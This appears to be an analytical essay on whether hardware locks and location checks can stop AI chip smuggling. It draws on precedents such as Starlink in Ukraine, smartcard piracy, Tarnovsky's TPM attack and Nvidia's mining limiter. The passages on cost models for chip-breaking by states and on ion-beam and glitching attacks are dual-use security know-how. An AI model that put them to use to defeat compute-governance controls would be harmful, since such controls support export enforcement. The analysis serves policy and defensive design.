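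In January 2025 DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, as it had already done in much of Europe. It argued that enforcing airspace rules was the job of the authorities, who could now use Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position. The old zones had also delayed police and firefighters who needed to fly in them. In the terms used for AI chips, DJI gave up disabling drones and left regulators to rely on reporting and investigation. That may be adequate for careless hobbyists, whom police can locate and fine, but not for soldiers, who turn the signal off.

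### Starlink terminals in Ukraine

SpaceX's Starlink provides satellite internet through a small dish, called the terminal. Its satellites aim their beams at cells on the ground roughly 24 km across, so the network needs each terminal's approximate location. SpaceX can refuse service in a country or a single cell, and changing a terminal's software would not get it a connection where the satellites don't provide one.

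Starlink does not offer service in Russia, but by early 2024 Russian troops were using it in occupied Ukraine. Traders had bought terminals in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, often activated them there, and resold them to Russian buyers. SpaceX said it had not sold any to Russia.

Location locks could not solve this problem because Ukrainian and Russian troops used the same kind of terminal within a few kilometres of each other. Blocking every cell near the front would have cut off Ukrainian units too. In autumn 2022, Ukrainian soldiers had already reported losing their connections as they advanced into territory where service was limited.

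Russia later put terminals on attack drones so that operators could steer them from far away. In early 2026 SpaceX first made terminals in Ukraine stop working above a certain speed, reportedly about 75 km/h, which affected drones more than troops on foot. In February SpaceX and the Ukrainian government introduced a whitelist, under which only terminals registered with the Ukrainian authorities would work in the country, regardless of where they were bought.

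Ukrainian officials said that Russian units lost communications along much of the front and halted some assaults. Russian military bloggers also complained about the loss. AFP, using maps from the Institute for the Study of War, calculated that Ukraine recaptured about 200 square kilometres in five days in the middle of the month, its fastest gains since 2023. The institute thought the Starlink block had probably helped, but it is hard to tell how much. Around the same time, Russia was restricting Telegram, which its soldiers also relied on. These reports also cover only the first weeks, before Russian units had much time to adapt.

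Russian agents tried to get around the whitelist by offering Ukrainians money to register terminals for them, and Ukraine's security service warned that anyone who agreed could face prosecution. Ukrainian hackers set up a fake registration service and said that Russian soldiers had sent it the details of more than 2,000 terminals. Some Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers also lost service because they had not registered in time. An approved list for AI chips would attract similar fraud, so the registry would have to check who was applying.

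### GPS receivers and stolen tractors

Many civilian GPS receivers stop giving a position above about 18 km altitude or 1,000 knots (515 metres a second), which makes them harder to use for guiding ballistic missiles. The limits come from export controls, and the receiver's software applies them. Some manufacturers block a receiver only if it exceeds both limits, but others block it if it exceeds either one, which has caused trouble for amateurs who send slow balloons to 30 km. Someone who can write receiver software can leave the limits out, and a state with a missile programme can build its own receivers. It is unclear whether the limits have delayed any such programme.

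In spring 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine. A local contact told CNN that some of it went to Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away, where the thieves found it had been locked remotely. The machines could send their position and receive commands over a mobile connection. The contact said the thieves were looking for people who could bypass the lock, and that the machines would still be worth money as parts. There is no reliable public account of whether they ran again. Some American farmers had for years used cracked John Deere software from Ukraine to do their own repairs, so a bypass was at least plausible.

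### Locks in the device and locks in a service

The locks differ in how much power the maker keeps after the sale:

| Lock | What the maker can do later | What happens if the holder stays offline |
|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver limits | Usually nothing | The limits stay in place |
| Relocation detector | Refuse the next unlock code | The machine works until somebody moves it |
| DJI zones before 2025 | Send a new map | The drone keeps the old map |
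| John Deere remote lock | Send a command to stop | The command doesn't arrive |
| Starlink | End the service | The terminal has no internet access |

A lock inside the device keeps working if the maker goes bankrupt or an enemy cuts the network. But if the maker misjudges a buyer, it can't correct the mistake later, as with the Tsugami lathes that nobody could disable from Japan. Relocation detectors partly avoid this problem because a smuggler who moves the machine has to ask the maker for a code. DJI's drones didn't require such a code, so a user with modified software had no reason to contact the company again.

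SpaceX could act against terminals that traders had sold years earlier because a terminal is useless without SpaceX's satellites. An AI chip, like a lathe, works without its maker's help. Makers have some leverage because they provide support and parts, and JMTBA (2024) warns that a user who breaks a promise about one machine may lose service on others. But Russian plants have used local repair firms and intermediaries to keep machines running.

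Even an expiring licence would give a chipmaker less power than SpaceX has. A terminal needs a satellite connection that it cannot produce itself, but a cracked chip would not need the licence server's permission to run.

Customers may also resist a lock that works through a live service. Ukraine's army came to depend on a satellite network whose coverage a foreign company could change during a battle, and in autumn 2022 some of its troops lost their connections that way. A government buying thousands of AI chips would have similar reasons to worry about a licence server in the United States, even if it did not intend to smuggle them.

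## What a state can do that hobbyists cannot

Most of the people who broke consoles and phones had little money. Huang read the first Xbox's key with a homemade tap, and Gaasedelen had never glitched a chip before he started on the Xbox One. A government that wanted to run smuggled AI chips could assign hundreds of engineers to break their restrictions and would have no reason to announce their success.

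When IBM launched an early security module for banks, it proposed ranking attackers in three classes: clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders, and funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists (Anderson 2020, *Tamper Resistance*). Anderson thought the ranking was becoming dated because outsiders now rent the equipment of the top class. A focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and rewire the circuits inside a chip, rents for about $100 an hour.

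Commercial pirates and companies that sell to governments fall between the hobbyist and the state. Court cases have exposed some of their work, so the public record on them is better than on intelligence services.

### Pay-TV pirates and their laboratories

A satellite broadcaster sends one scrambled signal to a whole continent and gives each subscriber a smartcard, a plastic card with a processor that computes the keys to the channels. Broadcasters usually held film rights for only one or two countries and could not sell cards elsewhere, which created a black market. When *Star Trek* was scrambled on British satellite channels in 1993, Germans could not get it legally at any price. Anderson writes that many computer science students in Europe, who had watched the show on those channels for years, then took up card hacking.

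Cards of the same type often shared a secret key, so a pirate who extracted it could sell forged cards. The profits paid for better tools. By the late 1990s, some pirates were hiring commercial laboratories that normally took chips apart to look for patent infringements. Many of these laboratories were in Canada, where copying the cards was not a crime until 2002.

DirecTV, an American broadcaster, destroyed an estimated 100,000 pirate cards in one evening by sending code through its broadcast signal, according to Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack*. Pirates could not avoid the code because their cards had to receive the signal to work.

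The companies that made the cards had laboratories too. NDS, which supplied DirecTV, hired Christopher Tarnovsky, a former satellite pirate profiled in Zetter's *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All* (2008), to help it combat piracy. Two other NDS employees reverse-engineered the card of EchoStar, DirecTV's main competitor, and wrote a report on its weaknesses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (2008), an unknown person then posted a method for reverse-engineering the card online in December 2000, and EchoStar replaced all the affected cards for $94.6 million. Satellite Today's *U.S. District Court Rules For Dish In Conditional Access Suit* (2008) reports that more than 9 million cards were replaced, at a cost of about $10 each.

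EchoStar sued NDS over the leak, but the jury rejected the accusation and found only that NDS had illegally intercepted EchoStar's signal once, in a test. It awarded less than $2,000. The Ninth Circuit then ordered EchoStar to pay $17.9 million of NDS's legal fees (*EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC*, 2010), and the Supreme Court declined to hear a further challenge (Advanced Television, *Supreme Court win for NDS*, 2012).

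A rival company had privately worked out the card's weaknesses, regardless of who posted the method. Outsiders would probably never have learned of the company's report without the lawsuit.

### Tarnovsky's attack on a security chip

After NDS fired him, Tarnovsky set up a business analysing chips. At a conference in February 2010, he showed how he had broken a chip made by the German company Infineon. Computer makers used the chip as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip that stores encryption keys and serves as a root of trust.

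GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) outlines Tarnovsky's method. He bought chips in bulk for pennies apiece, took them apart and photographed each layer to make a map. He then used an ion beam workstation to get through the protective wire mesh of an intact chip without setting off its defences. Once inside, he could read the processor's instructions, because the processor had to handle them unencrypted.

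The research took him six months and would have cost about $200,000 commercially. Once he had the method, he could get into another chip in six or seven hours.

Infineon said it had known about this type of attack and considered the risk manageable because "you are just attacking one computer", according to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*. The industry group behind the TPM standard said it had never claimed that a well-equipped physical attack was impossible. This is a reasonable answer for laptops, since someone who steals one machine gets only one owner's files. But a smuggler with a thousand valuable processors might be willing to repeat the six- or seven-hour attack on each one.

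### Companies that break phones for governments

In early 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help it read the locked iPhone 5c of a gunman from an attack in San Bernardino, California. It dropped the case in March when an outside party supplied a way to get into the phone.

The FBI's director, James Comey, said the price of hacking the San Bernardino phone was more than he would earn in his remaining seven years and four months in office. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that NBC News calculated this as about $1.3 million. Reuters' *The FBI Paid Less Than People Thought to Hack the San Bernardino* (2016) put the cost below $1 million. Tucker reported for the Associated Press that Senator Dianne Feinstein gave a figure of $900,000 the following year, and that the FBI considered both the figure and the seller's name classified. Comey said the method would work on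 other phones of the same model running the same version of the software, so the FBI had bought a class break, though a narrow one.

That price is a poor measure of how hard the phone was to open, because the FBI was paying partly for speed. Sergei Skorobogatov, a Cambridge researcher, set out to show that the FBI did not need Apple's help, and had a working attack by August. According to Anderson, Skorobogatov copied the phone's memory chip, guessed a few PINs and restored the copy before the phone locked him out. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, so at six guesses a time he would need at most 1,667 rounds.

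Published accounts disagree about who sold the FBI the method. Anderson credits Cellebrite, an Israeli company that makes phone-breaking tools, and says it exploited checkm8, the iPhone boot ROM flaw. InformationWeek's *FBI Paid iPhone Hackers $1.3 Million, Report Claims* cites a Washington Post report that the method came from a group of hackers, at least one of whom sold such flaws for profit. If Anderson is right about checkm8, somebody was using the flaw about three and a half years before axi0mX published it.

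Sellers have good reason to keep flaws secret. Chawake (2026), in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*, reported that a July 2026 lawsuit accused a researcher of stealing trade secrets connected with usbliter8, an "unpatchable" iPhone exploit, and that a judge ordered the exploit taken offline. Antipov (2026), in *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть, а чтобы подороже*, reported that its finders had wanted to rent the flaw out and had not told Apple. Here the law was helping to keep a break secret, whereas Sony had used it against people who published one.

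Methods developed for governments can spread to other users. AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (November 2026) described a security report in which criminals accounted for most detections of iPhone spyware that once only governments had used. Smugglers could likewise obtain a method they could not have paid to develop.

### What intelligence agencies have tried

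Documents that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2015 describe talks on extracting a secret key from Apple's A4, the processor in the iPhone 4. Researchers gave the talks in 2011 and 2012 at a conference sponsored by the CIA. One approach was to measure signals the chip gave off while it worked, and another was to take the chip apart. Every device with that processor contained the same key, so a single success would have let the agency decrypt and study the firmware of them all. The documents do not show whether either approach worked.

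According to Anderson, Snowden reported that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had copied the keys of millions of SIM cards by hacking the systems that the manufacturer Gemalto used to load keys into the cards. This was easier than opening the cards to extract the keys.

A signal-delay check on AI chips would be exposed to the same kind of theft if the factory generated each chip's signing key and kept a copy. Anderson discusses having the chip create its own key pair and export only the public key. This slows production and requires a good random number generator on the chip, but it leaves no list of private keys to steal.

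### What a state adds and what it may lack

A state's laboratories are probably a smaller advantage than they used to be. A government can use its own laboratories and the failure-analysis laboratories where chip companies study why their products break, but private customers can buy much of the same work. Anderson reports that Chinese companies charge about 30 cents per logic gate to reconstruct a circuit, so reconstructing a smartcard with 100,000 gates costs about $30,000. At that rate, reconstructing a whole AI processor would cost billions, but an attacker needs to understand only the parts that enforce the lock.

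A state's bigger advantage is its access to people. Chris Rohlf (2024), a security researcher who compares chip controls to DRM, expects states to target the systems where engineers write source code, and the engineers' own devices. A state can also threaten an employee or the employee's family. Fahd, who bribed AT&T staff to unlock phones, went to prison because Hong Kong extradited him, but an intelligence officer who stays in their own country runs little risk of extradition.

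A state can also afford to ruin chips while it learns. Destroying 200 processors worth $30,000 each costs $6 million, which is far beyond a hobbyist's budget but small for a national programme. A state can also keep a team on the problem for years without a product to sell.

A state's engineers can break locks without fearing copyright law at home. Ferguson withheld his attack on HDCP because he worried about prosecution under American law, and Sony sued Hotz over the PlayStation 3 key. Such laws have probably delayed some public breaks, so the history of consumer devices may make locks look stronger than they would be against people the law does not restrain.

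Secrecy has drawbacks, though. Console hackers publish partial results, and strangers correct and extend them. A secret team can read everything outsiders publish but can't ask them for help. Secrecy is also harder to maintain as an operation grows. Ten specialists can keep a method to themselves for years more easily than a workforce that modifies 100,000 processors in dozens of buildings can.

### The cost of unlocking many chips

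A simple formula separates the cost of finding an attack from the cost of using it:

total = F + nv

The average cost per chip is F/n + v, where F is the fixed cost of research, n is the number of chips, and v is the cost of repeating the attack on each chip.

One hypothetical attack is a class break that costs $50 million to find and nothing to repeat. Another needs no research but costs $10,000 in laboratory work per chip.

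| Chips unlocked | Class break, total | Class break, per chip | Per-device attack, total | Per-device attack, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50 million | $500,000 | $1 million | $10,000 |
| 5,000 | $50 million | $10,000 | $50 million | $10,000 |
| 100,000 | $50 million | $500 | $1 billion | $10,000 |

The class break and the per-chip attack cost the same at 5,000 chips (50,000,000 / 10,000). A small smuggler could never justify the class break, but it would be very cheap for a state that wanted 100,000 chips.

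C4ADS (2026), the research group that traced machine tools to Russia, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion. The per-device attack, at $10,000 a chip, would add a third to that cost, and the class break would add less than 2%. A buyer with no other source of good chips might pay for either attack.

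Rohlf argues that a lock must be extremely costly to defeat and that the cost must grow at least in proportion to the number of devices. In the formula, v must be large. A lock with the same programming mistake in every chip fails this test, because one exploit works on all of them. A lock that forces the attacker to extract a different key from each chip with custom equipment may pass.

It is not enough for the total cost of an attack to rise in proportion to the number of chips, because every smuggler can afford an attack that costs $50 a chip. Rohlf also points out that a lock is no use unless every sufficiently powerful processor has one, since an adversary will buy whichever kind is easiest to use.

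### Do physical attacks scale?

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, is more optimistic about physical attacks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and divides adversaries into three tiers:

| Tier | Realistic attacks | What the defence should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial companies avoiding fees or reporting | Weak firmware, flaws in licence checks, disguised workloads | Make cheating cost more than complying |
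| Well-funded non-state groups | Glitching, and measuring a chip's power use or radio emissions to work out its secrets | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| States | Editing circuits, probing inside chips, planting backdoors during design or manufacture | Make tampering detectable afterwards |

Ansari says that a state could open and alter individual chips, but that such attacks "do not scale" because repeating them on thousands of chips would be economically implausible. In Ansari's view, the greater danger from a state is a backdoor planted during design or manufacturing, which would appear in a whole production run.

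Tarnovsky's figures allow a rough test of the claim about scale. Suppose that a laboratory needs 6.5 hours per chip, as he did, and that an hour costs $200, half for the workstation and half for the operator. The labour rate is an assumption. Then:

cost per chip = 6.5 × $200 = $1,300

time for 10,000 chips = 6.5 × 10,000 = 65,000 hours

Twenty workstations running day and night would finish the work in about four and a half months, at a cost of $13 million. The chips would be worth $300 million.

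An AI processor would be much harder to work on than the 2010 chip, because its circuits are far smaller and it shares a package with stacks of memory. If each processor took ten times as long, the cost would rise to $13,000 a chip, still less than half the purchase price. To finish in the same time, the state would need 200 workstations and their operators. The operators may be the real limit, since Anderson says that skilled reverse engineers, rather than equipment, are in short supply.

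Breakage might cost more than labour. If one chip in five is ruined in the process, a state has to buy 12,500 chips to get 10,000 working ones. The 2,500 ruined chips cost $75 million, or $7,500 per working chip, almost six times the $1,300 of laboratory work. Some ways of reading a key always destroy the chip. If every chip has its own key, these methods are useless to a smuggler, because the key belongs to a chip that no longer works.

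So Ansari's claim holds for attacks that are slow, destructive or made up of many delicate steps, but the arithmetic does not support it for an attack that needs one precise operation per chip. The claim also leaves out class breaks that a state could find by opening a few chips, as pay-TV pirates did with smartcards.

Ansari proposes countering a state by making tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do with seals, rather than trying to prevent it. Skorobogatov's slides, *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (2011), support the technical premise that attacks that penetrate a chip leave evidence or destroy the chip. But someone has to examine the chip afterwards, which could work under a treaty that lets inspectors into data centres. An American inspector will not be examining smuggled processors in a Chinese military laboratory, and could only notice that they were missing from where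 they should have been.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small "security blocks" among the circuits of an AI processor, each performing a simple task that the chip needs to work. A block works only while it has an unexpired licence. To renew the licence, the block generates a random number, an outside authority signs it, and the block checks the signature. The chip therefore stops when renewals stop, even if nobody can reach it to switch it off. The authority could renew licences only for chips in permitted locations, though Petrie leaves the choice of who gets renewals to others.

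Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The main adversary is a secret non-state project with about $1 billion and serious hardware expertise. The "ambitious" version of the goal is to stop a state that openly tries to unlock chips it has. A budget of $1 billion is $100,000 for each of 10,000 chips, more than three times what the Chinese universities paid, so the project would do better to buy more chips elsewhere if it could.

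The attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Suppose that means 5,000 separate edits, each with a 99.9% chance of success, and that failures are independent. The chance of getting through all of them is:

0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.007

Fewer than one chip in a hundred would survive. At ten minutes per edit, each attempt would also occupy a workstation for about 35 days. Ansari's claim that physical attacks do not scale looks right for this design. Glitching would face a similar problem, since Bliss needed two successful glitches in one start-up and this design could require thousands.

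A state would therefore look for something all the blocks share. A mistake in the design would appear in every copy, and a stolen signing key would produce valid licences for any chip. Petrie acknowledges both dangers and proposes mixing several kinds of block, using different keys for different batches, and requiring several independent parties to approve each signature. These measures would make a spy's job harder, but they depend on organisations as much as on hardware. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against glitching and attacks that measure a chip's power use.

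The main version of the block stores only a public key, so it holds no secret to steal. A signal-delay check would still depend on a private key inside the chip. Nobody has built a working prototype of the off-switch design, so its strength and weaknesses are still theoretical.

### How chips have reached China so far

Smugglers have not needed any of this. The known cases involve traders, shell companies and false paperwork, much as most of Russia's new machine tools arrived through dealers. C4ADS traced three routes from public records:

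- Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought the 56 chips mentioned above through little-known companies, inside much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.
- From 2023 to 2025, traders sent 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.
- Megaspeed, which news reports call the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia, brought in $4.6 billion of it from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS says its owners may have ties to China. This does not show that the chips went there.

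American prosecutors describe similar methods. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three men who allegedly faked end-user certificates for buyers in Thailand. When one drafted a sales pitch that mentioned China, another told him to delete every reference to it. In October 2023 they allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips. This appears to be the plot that the Washington Examiner described as involving 600 chips, though a server usually contains several. The order failed because one company's compliance checks caught it.

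Prosecutors said that two men used a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, to send 400 Nvidia A100 processors to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of routing $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company. He has pleaded not guilty.

These are only the schemes that were detected, and C4ADS thinks its own count is far too low. They are also weak evidence about smugglers' technical ability, because the chips had no location lock to defeat and forging a certificate was enough.

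With a lock in place, the same forged certificate would still get the servers out of the United States, but the chips might then stop working or report that they had moved. For the first time, traders would need a technical way to defeat the lock, and few could afford to develop a class break for a few hundred processors. A government could develop one and give it to the traders, who would continue to handle the paperwork.

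## How AI chips differ from consoles, discs and phones

Supporters of chip locks have also used consumer devices as evidence. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a security module for every data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running if its software was out of date or if it lacked a current operating licence where the rules required one. CNAS argues that much of the technology is already in everyday use. The iPhone blocks unauthorised apps, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use a Trusted Platform Module to prevent cheating.

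Of Google's data centers, online games and the iPhone, only the iPhone closely resembles a smuggled chip. Google owns the chips it checks and controls physical access to them, so its system doesn't have to withstand attacks by whoever holds the chip. Gamers who cheat do attack devices they hold, but a game company can block them from its servers and loses little if a few get through. The iPhone has to enforce Apple's rules on a device in its owner's hands, and its record is mixed. The checkm8 flaw left every model from 2011 to 2017 vulnerable to jailbreaking, while the Secure Enclave, the separate processor that guards the passcode, has resisted attacks better.

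Rohlf praised the examples in CNAS's section on the track record of similar technology and agreed that the Secure Enclave had largely remained secure. But he argued that an adversary would invest far more in defeating an export-control lock than anyone invests in jailbreaking an iPhone, and would therefore find any flaws in the lock.

CNAS had conceded part of this, noting that commercial versions are not usually built to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. It proposed starting with firmware licences, then making chips that show signs of tampering for places open to inspectors, and only later trying to make them tamper-proof. It estimated that the engineering would take 18 months to four years, and suggested a public prize for finding security flaws in current AI chips. The module would also force owners to install patches. Rohlf doubted that patching would be so simple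 on a chip in an adversary's hands, and the history of consoles supports him when the flaw is in the boot ROM.

### Fewer devices, each worth much more

Sony and Nintendo sold consoles by the tens of millions, and nobody would have tried to track each one. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That many chips provide a great deal of computing power, but a registry could still list each one. Each chip can also have its own key, so a stolen key need not expose other devices the way it did with DVD players.

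Honest chip owners also have a reason to cooperate, unlike DVD player owners, who gained nothing from region locks. CNAS (2025) describes location verification as a way for owners to prove that their chips are not in China. That proof would be useful to a data centre operator who wants to buy more chips.

AI chips cost about $30,000 each, though, so an attacker can justify laboratory work that would make no sense for a console.

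### Large sites and their neighbours

A jailbroken console can run in a bedroom, but a large cluster of AI chips needs far more power, as well as fast connections between the chips. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to 7 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 6,000 American homes use.

This concentration should help a verifier. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, processors in a cluster can check one another's locations, so moving one unnoticed would mean moving all those around it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, accepts that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that the operator of a large data centre would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips.

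That argument holds as long as each chip has to be attacked separately. A class break, in which one attack works on every chip of the same type, would make the thousandth chip as easy to attack as the first. Large sites are also conspicuous only to people who are free to inspect them. An American official can visit a data centre in Malaysia and ask where the servers went. In China, the officials who could see a large site's electricity bill may not object to the site.

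### A lock Nvidia has already tried

AI chips depend on their maker more than disc players did. They need drivers, the software that lets an operating system use them, and they sometimes break under heavy use. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia could add location checks with a firmware update, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. The film studios had no such way to change a DVD player after it was sold.

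But a smuggler has no reason to install that update, and a chip can keep running on old drivers. Repairs also give Nvidia little control over smuggled chips. By mid-2025, several small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia processors that the United States had banned from export to China, and one said it could repair up to 500 a month.

Nvidia had discouraging results when it restricted a processor through its drivers. In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not get them. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the RTX 3060, due on 25 February, would mine at about half speed. The limiter recognised and slowed the calculations used to mine Ethereum, then the most popular currency among owners of these cards, but let games run normally.

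Nvidia defeated the first version of its mining limiter by accidentally releasing a driver without it, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. It then put a revised limiter in most of its range. The mining company NiceHash fully bypassed the revised limiter after "a full year", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested the bypass on an RTX 3080 Ti. The bypass raised the card's mining speed by roughly 40%, from 77 million calculations a second to about 109 million. A card with a newer version of the limiter stayed slow.

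Nvidia dropped the hashrate limiter in October 2022 through a driver update whose release notes did not mention it, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). Ethereum had abandoned mining the month before, so the restriction no longer had a purpose.

The limiter controlled what a card was used for rather than where it was used, and Nvidia presumably spent less on protecting it than it would on a national-security lock. Still, it is the closest precedent in one respect, because the same company tried to restrict the same kind of processor, and people could earn money from every unit they unlocked. The driver Nvidia released by accident is the most worrying part, because anyone who had saved a copy could keep using it. An AI chipmaker that released unlocked firmware with a valid signature even once would have the same trouble getting it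 back.

### What the holder stands to gain

Chen's team designed the Xbox One to resist attacks that cost no more than the price of ten games. No comparable cost ceiling exists for attacks on AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that secretly evading the rules could give a chip's users large economic or military advantages. A government may therefore value an unlocked chip at well over its market price.

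The defences this would require are unfinished. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses chips that keep a visible trace of tampering and chips that respond to it, for instance by erasing their secrets. According to the paper, adding either protection to the most advanced AI processors, affordably and in large numbers, remains an unsolved challenge.

How much a holder gains from breaking a lock also depends on what other chips are available. The United States now allows some sales of the H200, an older Nvidia processor, to China. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of them were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and that several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000. A buyer who can get H200s legally has little reason to pay someone to unlock a smuggled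 one. Buyers would have the strongest motive to break locks on newer chips that China cannot buy. Linux on the PlayStation 3 similarly gave hobbyists less reason to break the console's locks, but it gave them everything they wanted, while a leading AI developer would still want faster chips than the H200.

### Finding a missing chip and stopping every copy

A film or game lock has to hold on every device, because one leaked copy can supply everyone else, as happened with *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Unlocking one AI chip adds only that chip to a smuggler's supply. A film lock that failed on a tenth of devices would be useless, but a check that missed a tenth of diverted chips would still alert investigators to the rest.

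A location check can also be useful without stopping anything. Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 chips, and 2% of those that haven't been diverted stop responding each year because they break or their owners retire them. That is about 2,000 chips a year, or five to six a day across all sites. If 1,000 chips in one building stopped responding in the same week, the difference would be obvious. Small diversions would be much harder to detect because they look like ordinary breakdowns.

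American investigators already use a simpler form of detection. Reason magazine (2025) quoted a Reuters report that the authorities had hidden tracking devices in selected chip shipments. A tracker in the packaging can lead investigators to the people who receive the chips, though it doesn't affect the chips themselves.

The contrast with films is weaker than it first appears, because an AI model is itself a file. A developer can train a model on smuggled chips and then copy it without limit. Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, argued that a kill switch would be of little use once the model was finished. The value of detection also depends heavily on how quickly officials act on it. If training takes three months and they need six to act on an alert, the developer will already have the model. Officials could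 still interfere with the next one, and with serving the finished model to large numbers of users, which also takes many chips.

### The CSET assessment and its critics

*Tracking AI Chips* is also about detection. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote it for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026. They assessed whether each way of locating a chip was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Video inspections, satellite positioning and inventory software each failed at least one criterion. Only physical inspections and the signal-delay check, which CSET calls ping-based location verification, met all four.

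Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team had compared inspections with pings in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. That is a strong result about relative cost, but it depends on the simulation's assumptions, and nobody has yet run a large ping system against determined smugglers. CSET would use inspections to follow up leads from pings.

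CSET argues only that the checks would flag chips that are out of place and force smugglers to spend money on getting around them. Feldgoise said this might deter some smuggling, but called the amount "unknowable". He said enforcement is meant to disrupt large smuggling rings, and he considered complete prevention impossible. The report also warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

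Measuring success would be difficult because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Feldgoise said the hidden share might be 50% or 90%. If investigators knew of 40,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 80,000 at the lower share and 400,000 at the higher one. If detected cases rose after a ping system started, that could mean smuggling had grown or that the system was catching more of it.

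Some of CSET's recommendations address weaknesses that older locks also had. CSET wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. It also wants a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Makers of DVD players had such a conflict because players that ignored region codes sold better.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* is more hostile. It argues that tracking would create new vulnerabilities and impose large costs on trustworthy American companies while doing little to stop Chinese developers. It recommends that the government instead vet customers, supervise resellers and monitor cloud services. AI Frontiers answers that even an insecure check gives an early signal of suspicious activity, which lets BIS concentrate its efforts and raises smugglers' risk of getting caught.

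The two positions can be combined. Shell companies and forged certificates have been defeating vetting, and a ping could show investigators which certificates to doubt. The objection about vulnerabilities is harder to answer, because any new function in a chip's firmware gives hackers something else to attack, and honest customers would bear that risk too.

### Fingerprints instead of stored keys

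CSET's preferred check still depends on a secret key inside the chip. Researchers have published physical attacks on chip attestation, and Nvidia does not design its version to resist advanced attacks by someone who has the hardware. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, therefore propose identifying a processor by small differences that arise in manufacturing, so that no stored key is needed. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of processor most AI chips are.)

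The method makes a chip's processing units race each other. An H200 has more than a hundred of these units. Each one adds 1 to a shared counter and records the number it found there, which shows its place in the order. The order differs slightly from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint. A random number from the verifier, called the seed, determines which units take part and how long each waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the maker records its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, a trusted server sends the chip one of those seeds, times the reply and compares the result with the record.

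The researchers compare two fingerprints by adding up the differences between their entries. If the recorded fingerprint is (3, 1, 2, 4), a reply of (3, 2, 1, 4) differs from it by 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, while a reply of (1, 4, 3, 2) differs by 2 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 8. The first reply is more likely to have come from the right chip.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200s, running each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two. They identified the right chip from a single reply 98.8% of the time, and from the better of two replies every time (the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 98.5%).

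These are good results for a first attempt, but picking one chip out of 24 is much easier than picking it out of 100,000. The researchers still have to find out whether fingerprints survive transport, ageing and temperature changes, and whether anyone could imitate a chip well enough to respond in its place. They suggest developing many fingerprinting functions and keeping some in reserve.

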